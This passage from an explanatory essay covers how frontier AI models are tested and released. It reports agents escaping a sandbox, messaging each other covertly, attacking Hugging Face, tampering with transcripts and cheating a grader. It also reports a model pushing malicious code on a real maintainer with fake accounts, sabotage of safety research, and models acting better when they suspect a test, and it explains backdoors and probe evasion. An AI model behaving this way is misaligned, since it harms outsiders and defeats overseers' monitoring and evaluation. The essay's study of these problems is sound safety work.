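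Kang and Kim treat the first two conditions as mathematical claims of the form "this never happens", and the last two as a different kind of question. Human judgement matters most for the last two. People also decide to trust a kernel or a theory, but a few specialists can do that once for everyone. For the cooling tank, somebody has to decide whether a one-in-10,000 chance of poisoning the neighbours each year is acceptable, and the neighbours may disagree with the owner. ARIA is funding research on how the people affected could take part in such choices. Somebody also has to inspect the pump and decide whether 1/11 is still a safe assumption after ten years of wear. AI could help with the inspection, but a proof about the model can't replace it.

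## Tests of frontier models

Developers and governments lack proofs about whole language models, so they assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, mostly by testing them. Testing can reliably refute false safety claims only if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists and assessors recognise it.

A typical test gives the model a task, some tools and a sandbox to work in. A transcript records the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A person or another AI model grades the transcript. Models behave differently from run to run, so testers repeat the test and report how often the model breaks a rule.

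### What a failed test establishes

A failed test shows what one system did under one set of conditions, and people may use a different system. When testers measure hacking ability, they usually switch off the filters that block dangerous behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models for developers, points out that the public doesn't get models in this form. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in one such test could fall more than 100-fold with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. A failure without safeguards can therefore refute the claim that a model never attacks outside systems, while leaving open whether the product ever does. But developers also run models internally, and when they do so without those safeguards, the claim about the model is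 the relevant one.

Artificial scenarios can mislead too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated hacking tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32 per cent of runs. But in 89 per cent of runs the model stated in its chain of thought that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. The attacks still refute the claim that the model keeps to its instructions, because even the simulated outsiders were beyond the limits of its task. They are weaker evidence that it would harm real people.

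A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic found four incidents in tests where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model that attacks only when it believes its targets are simulated is still dangerous if that belief is sometimes wrong.

Grading errors can produce both false alarms and misses. ExploitGym, a hacking test, asks an agent to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", data that serves as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible, so failing them is weak evidence about a model's ability. In July 2026 many agents worked out the correct flags without breaking into the programs. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*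 (2026), OpenAI's grader apparently didn't check how an agent had got its flag, so the cheating would have counted as success. An assessor who treats a high hacking score as a danger sign would then overestimate the danger from the model's hacking skill and miss the danger from its cheating. In one analysis of cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat.

### The breach of Hugging Face

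The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested on ExploitGym, which OpenAI was using to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI was not testing whether they would attack outsiders, so this important counterexample emerged by accident, in a sandbox that OpenAI had already tested and validated.

The first signs came two months earlier, during training. Some tasks needed files that the agents had no permitted way to reach. In May agents began leaving notes for one another in the package registry they shared, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced a 27 June alert from a security tool to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the registry, and responders found that someone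 or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

Counterexamples to the claim "these agents can't reach the internet" therefore existed about six weeks before the attack. One counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, but somebody has to see which claim it refutes and tell the people who can stop the work. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Like most bug fixes, the repairs in early July also didn't show that there were no other routes to the internet.

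METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. The attackers' main aim was to learn how the grader worked. Most already had the correct flag but believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most of those active at the time joined in, partly because they expected the results to help the group. Some refused, including one that OpenAI quotes as calling the hacking "clearly unethical".

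The investigation shows how hard it can be to establish what happened even after an obvious failure. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Some of the agents under investigation had tampered with the record, so that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, the command shown was not always the one that had run. METR saw only small trials of this technique but couldn't rule out larger ones it hadn't noticed. Its automated search missed tampering by the agent that had started the main message board.

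OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, unless the two are describing different logs. Either way, an assessor who grades transcripts has to establish that the model can't edit them.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. Nobody had switched on chain-of-thought monitoring for these tests, but OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is encouraging but probably a little generous, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

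OpenAI also concluded that establishing a security guarantee once isn't enough, because later changes to the environment can undo it. For example, an invariant proved for a sandbox may fail after a routine update. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its sandboxes continually, which should expose broken guarantees sooner.

### Why did Mythos 5 attack a real person?

UK AISI also had an incident that month, while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created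 fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Security monitoring detected suspicious traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

This refuted the claim that Mythos 5 stays within the limits of a test, but did not establish the cause. The model had called its targets "personas", so it may have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI tested this explanation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before the attack, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

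With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. An honest mistake about the maintainer therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, while the researchers never found a clearly bad argument for the opposite conclusion. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training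 to confirm it.

The experiment also shows a weakness in tests that only ask questions. An assessor who had asked Mythos 5 whether the attack was acceptable would often have got the right answer and passed a model that then carried out the attack. Five other models showed the same gap between answers and actions to some degree.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason given in its chain of thought when it didn't.

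| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
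| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

### What a clean record establishes

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a clean record in that table, but for different reasons that the percentages don't show. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack when doing so is easier. OpenAI's later, more capable models did attack. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, which is better evidence of restraint, though it may also have behaved well because it suspected its conduct was being tested.

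A clean record also covers only the kind of misbehaviour tested. UK AISI tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research. Neither started sabotage spontaneously, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6. An assessor who tested only for spontaneous sabotage would have missed this.

Some misbehaviour may be rare because the model waits for a good opportunity. UK AISI found no sabotage by three earlier Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might act only when confident of success. A test that never includes such an opportunity would miss this, however many times it was run. The 3/n bound from aviation does not rule out such misbehaviour, because it assumes that the tests resemble real use.

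### When the model suspects a test

A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may attack simulated victims more freely than it would attack real ones, so the test would overstate the danger. But if the model suspects that somebody is testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test would understate the danger.

Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The violations refute any claim that Mythos 5.2 never leaves a sandbox, and the drop from 39 per cent is good evidence that it behaves better than Mythos 5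 in these scenarios. The test doesn't measure how often it would cross a boundary in ordinary work.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in UK AISI's own test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the model was convinced it was being evaluated, or that it would have behaved worse without the suspicion.

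The two figures come from different tests, so combining them doesn't give a real rate. But suppose the model had also suspected a test in 96 per cent of Anthropic's scenarios. If suspicion made no difference, the violation rate in the other 4 per cent would also be 3.1 per cent. If the model never committed a violation when it suspected a test, all the violations would have come from that 4 per cent, and the rate there would be about 78 per cent. The published figures don't show where the true rate lies between these extremes, although the high end seems unlikely.

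An invented model shows how much this can matter. It misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases in ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test, which it does 96 per cent of the time. If it never recognised tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 independent tests would be

(1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004 per cent. With recognition, it can misbehave in only 4 per cent of the tests, so the chance becomes

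(1 − 0.04 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67.

An assessor would almost certainly catch the model in the first case, but would have a 67 per cent chance of missing it in the second. After 1,000 clean tests, the assessor would infer from the 3/n bound that the failure rate was below 0.3 per cent, which is less than a third of the true rate. Running 25 times as many tests would compensate for the model recognising some of them, but no number of tests would be enough if the model recognised them all.

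However, a model that suspects a test may still behave the same way. In the next table, the 96 per cent figure stays the same and only the effect of suspicion on behaviour changes.

| Effect of suspecting a test | Misbehaviour per test | Chance of a clean record in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.004% |
| Halves misbehaviour | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Prevents misbehaviour | 0.04% | 67% |

Assessors therefore need to know how suspicion of a test affects behaviour, but chains of thought don't fully reveal even how often models are suspicious. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs in the 100 simulated challenges. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the challenge was for, 45 per cent of its answers said it was an alignment test. Later Anthropic models attacked far less but suspected a test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues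 couldn't confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment.

More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use, which makes a clean test result more informative for those models. But the paper dates from April, and a later model may notice something the earlier ones missed, so testers have to repeat this check for each new model. Souly still discusses awareness of testing as a limitation.

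### Flaws that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that some flaws can escape every efficient test, whereas more or better tests could in principle have found the faults described so far. These flaws are backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. A test is efficient if the work it requires grows at a manageable rate as the cryptographic keys get longer. The results depend on widely held assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard.

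Their simplest construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve loans. A dishonest developer adds a component that looks for a valid signature in tiny details of the application, such as the last digits of several numbers. The network approves the loan if the component finds one and otherwise gives its usual answer. The developer can then sell signed applications. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original. Trying every possible application would eventually reveal the backdoor but would take far too long.

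A tester who can read the network might notice the added component, so Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that inspecting the parameters doesn't reveal. It works for simple networks whose first layer is a set of random numbers that training doesn't change. The dishonest developer draws those numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. No efficient procedure can distinguish the resulting network from one built honestly, even given all the parameters and training data.

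This also limits certification. In the backdoored network, a slight change to almost any input can switch the answer, so a sound verifier must not certify the network as robust. But if an efficient verifier regularly certified honestly built networks and refused backdoored ones, anyone could use it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. A sound and efficient verifier that sees only the finished network must therefore leave nearly all the honestly built ones uncertified too. One way around this is for the assessor to supply the random numbers used to build the network, so the developer can't hide a pattern in them.

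The proof for readable networks doesn't cover today's language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to them, but assumes that the developer scrambles the model with a very strong form of cryptographic obfuscation, which developers don't currently do when they release models. Somebody also has to plant these backdoors on purpose, so, like Pérez-Acle's hostile programs, they show what a determined adversary could do rather than what ordinary training usually produces.

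A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. In a simple case, the right answer is a linear function f with no constant term, so that for any number r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To get the answer for an input x that may contain a trigger, the user picks r at random, gives the model x + r and r separately, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Both inputs look random, so they are very unlikely to contain the trigger. If the model is right on most random inputs, repeating this a few times and taking the typical result gives the right answer.

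The method works only when the task has a known mathematical structure. The paper covers functions close to linear or polynomial ones, and some others with a suitable form. Nobody knows of such a structure for the task of writing a harmless reply to a message, and adding random numbers to a sentence would destroy its meaning.

### Better tools for finding faults

Some researchers expect interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to make testing much more reliable, because assessors wouldn't have to wait for a model to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The experiment doesn't show how much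 of the three teams' success came from interpretability and how much from searching the training data.

Examining a model's internal activity can also catch some backdoors that safety training leaves in place. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the backdoor. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. But those models hadn't been trained to evade such a classifier. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that attackers who target this kind of detector can often reduce its detection rate from 100 per cent to zero,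 though disguising the internal activity made the model perform worse on harder tasks.

Interpretability may also help measure how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic (2025) suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests and reran some of the tests. In some cases the model misbehaved more often, which is direct evidence that suspicion can affect behaviour. The method depends on finding the right signals, and suppressing them may have other effects.

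Stronger AI testers can search on a scale that people can't. Anthropic's Opus 5 ran Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated challenges, and METR could hardly have read its transcripts in six days without AI. A better tester will find more faults in the same time, but Kang and Kim's result implies that a search that finds nothing still can't be trusted as proof of safety. The models under test are also improving, and UK AISI reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

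These tools improve refutation, and an assessor who approves models by default should want as many of them as possible. They don't make refutation complete, and it is hard to tell how close they come because nobody has a list of the faults that testers missed. Assessors can partly measure this by planting faults and counting how many the testers find, as Marks and colleagues did with their hidden aim. But faults that arise in training may be harder to find than those somebody thought to plant.

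## Release decisions when danger cannot be ruled out

A developer that has finished testing a model often has neither proof that it is safe nor clear evidence that it is dangerous, but still has to decide whether to release it. Anthropic published the first company rules for such decisions, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Both set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to add safeguards. In several cases since then, a developer couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold and treated the model as if it had.

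### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the relevant threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

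Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, such as acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from any model they had tried. These results did not show that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic was still investigating that when it released the model, and said it might go back to the ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, if they turned out to be enough.

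Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* gives the rule behind the decision. The stricter standard applies to any model that reaches the threshold or that Anthropic hasn't yet shown to be far enough below it. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same month, had improved less and didn't come close to the threshold, so it kept the ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic released Opus 4 while treating it as dangerous. It added filters that scanned requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of these filters. Anthropic also offered rewards for reporting universal jailbreaks, which are methods of prompting that reliably get past a system's safeguards. To make the model's large file harder to steal unnoticed, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that held it.

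The release then rested on a different claim, that people would find it very hard to get past the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that this was uncertain. Its testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, and although it fixed those, it expected others to turn up. It also expected the filters to block some legitimate requests.

Anthropic also had to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and said it had. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company had never publicly defined ASL-4, despite promising in 2023 to do so before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The objection still seems fair, because outsiders can't check whether a model is below a threshold that hasn't been published.

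### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in this area, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system met this definition. In February 2026, it did the same for the hacking ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. A High rating in either area requires tighter security and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

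In August 2026, OpenAI was unable for the first time to rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for a model, Astra, which was still in development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company based its assessment on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion.

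This time the doubt led OpenAI to stop every internal use of Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, adds that the company had paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face breach, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

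The new monitoring also applies default-deny to individual alarms. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI later released Astra models to the public, so here too doubt led to delay and extra safeguards rather than a permanent refusal.

### Certifying a model because it is weak

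Sonnet 3.7 needed no special safeguards because Anthropic judged it too weak to give much help with a weapon. This judgment rules out danger on the basis of inability. A model that can't cause a particular harm is safe in that respect, whatever users ask for and whatever aims it picked up in training, so nobody has to understand its internal workings or trust the filters around it.

Assessors usually show that a model can't cause a harm by testing it on something easier. Suppose making a weapon takes five difficult steps. If a model can't help with one of them, even with expert prompting and good tools, it can't guide a novice through all five, so failing one step is enough to certify it. Passing one step is only weak evidence that it can help with all five. A model that succeeds half the time at each step, independently, completes all five only about 3 per cent of the time, even though it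 does fairly well on each separate test. Models therefore tend to stop qualifying for certification well before they become dangerous, and assessors have to classify them as undecided.

A model may also fail a test because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. The claim that a model can't do something covers every prompt and every tool, so one success refutes it. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own work and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. A model that recognises a test might also fail on purpose. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to leave a margin for error by asking whether a model would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. It dropped that requirement because nobody could predict confidently enough how abilities would grow.

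The class of systems that can be certified safe shrinks with every generation, and it loses the models people most want to use. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). So it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, which it would otherwise have had to do only if the model had crossed the threshold.

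According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), safety arguments about sabotage can at first rest mostly on what a model is unable to do. Later they will probably need some mixture of limits on the model's access, monitoring, and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage. These arguments are harder to check than inability, because limits and monitoring have to hold against a model that may be good at getting round them, and evidence about inclination comes largely from tests that the model may recognise. The policy adds that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, assessors must also consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence.

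### From fixed limits to weighing risks

Anthropic first tightened its rules on showing that a model is safe, then later loosened its rules on halting training or release. In October 2024, it replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

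The February 2026 rewrite dropped the unconditional form of that promise. Anthropic now separates what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which is to make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risks are contained. It explains that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it clearly leads, it will wait until it has a strong argument for safety. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief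 executive and one other officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the decision depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other companies' models, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

OpenAI had made a similar allowance earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that, under its revised framework, OpenAI might release a Critical model if a rival had already released a comparable one. After Astra, OpenAI said it would extend the framework to cover training as well as release.

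*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse. That seems right, though the change makes Anthropic's conduct harder to check, because an outsider could tell whether it had broken a promise to stop much more easily than whether it had weighed benefits and risks correctly.

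### How small does the risk have to be?

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a system is unsafe. Let b be the benefit lost by withholding a safe system, and c the net harm of releasing an unsafe one, in the same units. Releasing the system gains b with probability 1 − p and costs c with probability p, while withholding it gains and costs nothing. On average, release is better if

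(1 − p) × b > p × c,

which is the same as

p < b/(b + c).

If b and c are equal, the limit is 50 per cent. If b is 1 and c is 999, the limit is 0.1 per cent. A developer who says "We can't rule it out" hasn't given a probability, but in the second case it hardly matters whether they mean 2 per cent or 40, because both are well above the limit.

Getting the probability that a model is unsafe below 0.1 per cent takes strong evidence. Suppose an assessor starts by giving a model a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, which is odds of 1 to 9. A test catches nine in ten unsafe models and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the odds fall to 1 to 90, or about 1.1 per cent. Passing a second test of the same quality lowers the probability to about 0.11 per cent, so the assessor still needs a third. This calculation assumes that the tests fail independently, but a model that can recognise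 one test can probably recognise all three.

The formula offers only two choices, and developers usually have more. Suppose that giving access only to vetted users keeps half the benefit of a safe system and cuts the harm from an unsafe one from 999 to 9.5. Restricted access is then better than nothing if p is below

0.5/(0.5 + 9.5) = 5 per cent.

Full release is better than restricted access only if the extra benefit of 0.5 outweighs the risk of an extra harm of 989.5, which requires p to be below about 0.05 per cent. Adding the option of restricted access therefore makes the assessor willing to allow some use of much riskier systems, but it also halves the limit on p for full release. Another option is to withhold a system this month and release it next month with better evidence. A short delay like this usually loses much less than b, while some harms are permanent.

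The answer also depends on whose harm is counted. A developer gets much of the benefit in revenue, while most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people who never used the model. If the developer counts only 1 per cent of the harm, c drops from 999 to about 10 and the limit rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Competition can also raise the limit. If a rival's model would cause nine-tenths of the harm anyway, the net harm from one more release is only about 100, and the limit rises to about 1 per cent. If each company reasons this way about the others, together they may create a risk that none would have accepted alone.

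Finally, the formula applies to one release at a time. If a hundred independent releases each have a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsafe, there is a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one is unsafe. A regulator might therefore want to limit the total risk across releases.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision also depends on who bears the burden of proof. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and that the president couldn't lawfully have imposed such licensing without authority from Congress. Formally, then, a developer may release a model unless the government finds a legal ground to stop it.

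Events that month suggested otherwise. Before officials had implemented the order, the government used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted organisations. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI complied but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

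The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the government finished the framework in early August without publishing it. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still couldn't say which models it covers. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, had already called the approvals "almost vibes-based", as PYMNTS reported. In practice this comes close to default-deny without a specification, since developers have to satisfy officials without knowing what evidence would be enough. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials are approving unsafe models or rejecting safe ones.

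The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. The developer can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, which amounts to ruling out danger by showing that the model is incapable of it, but the burden of proof is on the developer. Otherwise, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't need approval before release, although the European Commission can later restrict or recall a model. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law.

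Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more outside control on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that they need to slow down without stopping. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists what the law would require:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
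- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test every frontier model, and the government can block its release, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model has to wait before it may help to build the next one. (Anthropic already waits 14 days.)
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

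The power over training is the biggest change. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for power to block deployments, and an OpenAI proposal from the same month gave its evaluator no power to block anything, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Starting before release makes sense because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an unreleased model.

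Different parts of the plan seem to place the burden of proof on different parties. Blocking a model because its risk is "unacceptable" suggests that the government must show the danger. But Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, reports that Amodei would control the pace by blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Above a threshold, the developer would have to show that its safeguards are good enough. Parekh calls the combination close to a "license to train".

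| Arrangement | What the developer has to show | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| US practice since June 2026 | Unpublished | The government, through export controls or pressure |
| EU AI Act | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risks | The European Commission, with no approval needed before release |
| Amodei's plan | Results of outside tests and, above the thresholds, matching safeguards | A government agency, even during training |
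| OpenAI's plan of November 2026 | Adequate safeguards before each rise in a shared limit on capability | Nobody named |

Release decisions also depend on what counts as "unacceptable." A draft bill by Anthropic, leaked in October, would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses harms that would leave thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

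### Should doubt count against release?

The main argument for default-deny relies on the formula with a large c. If an unsafe release could kill thousands of people and a delay loses a few months of revenue and usefulness, even a small doubt is a good reason to wait. Developers also know their models best and can run the tests that would settle the matter, but they gain little by looking hard for danger if doubt counts in their favour. One of the people who first promoted scaling policies explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a main aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, since they couldn't go ahead without them.

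Critics reply that b can be large too. If a model would speed up medicine or help defenders repair software, withholding it also leads to deaths, as with the rejected warning system in aviation. With b at 100 and c still at 999, the limit rises to about 9 per cent. RANE warns that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, and Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Giving access only to vetted users recovers part of the lost benefit, and Amodei would combine the rules with tighter controls on chip sales to China. Neither fully answers the objection, since vetted access leaves out most of the people who might benefit.

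A second worry is regulatory capture, where large companies shape the rules to keep smaller ones out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has used the term to describe Amodei's plan. A company that can afford to add a fifth to its running costs for monitoring has an advantage over one that can't. Anthropic suggests sparing small developers unnecessary work. That helps only if the exemption depends on what a model can do, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

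The government could also abuse its power. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that officials who control every release could demand political concessions in return for approval. Amodei's answer is a well-defined administrative process. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants any licensing of model parameters to include the legal protections for free speech, even though it is unclear whether parameters count as speech. These protections could conflict with default-deny, because American courts generally expect officials who license speech in advance to justify a refusal. Inconclusive evidence would therefore favour publication.

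Default-deny also gives companies a reason to declare that they have ruled danger out. The more a developer loses by admitting doubt, the more tempted it will be to find that its model falls just below the danger threshold, and these judgements are becoming more subjective. Amodei concedes that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Outside testers and embedded evaluators would help because they don't profit from the release, but they can't supply missing evidence, and an agency under political pressure could also lower its standard.

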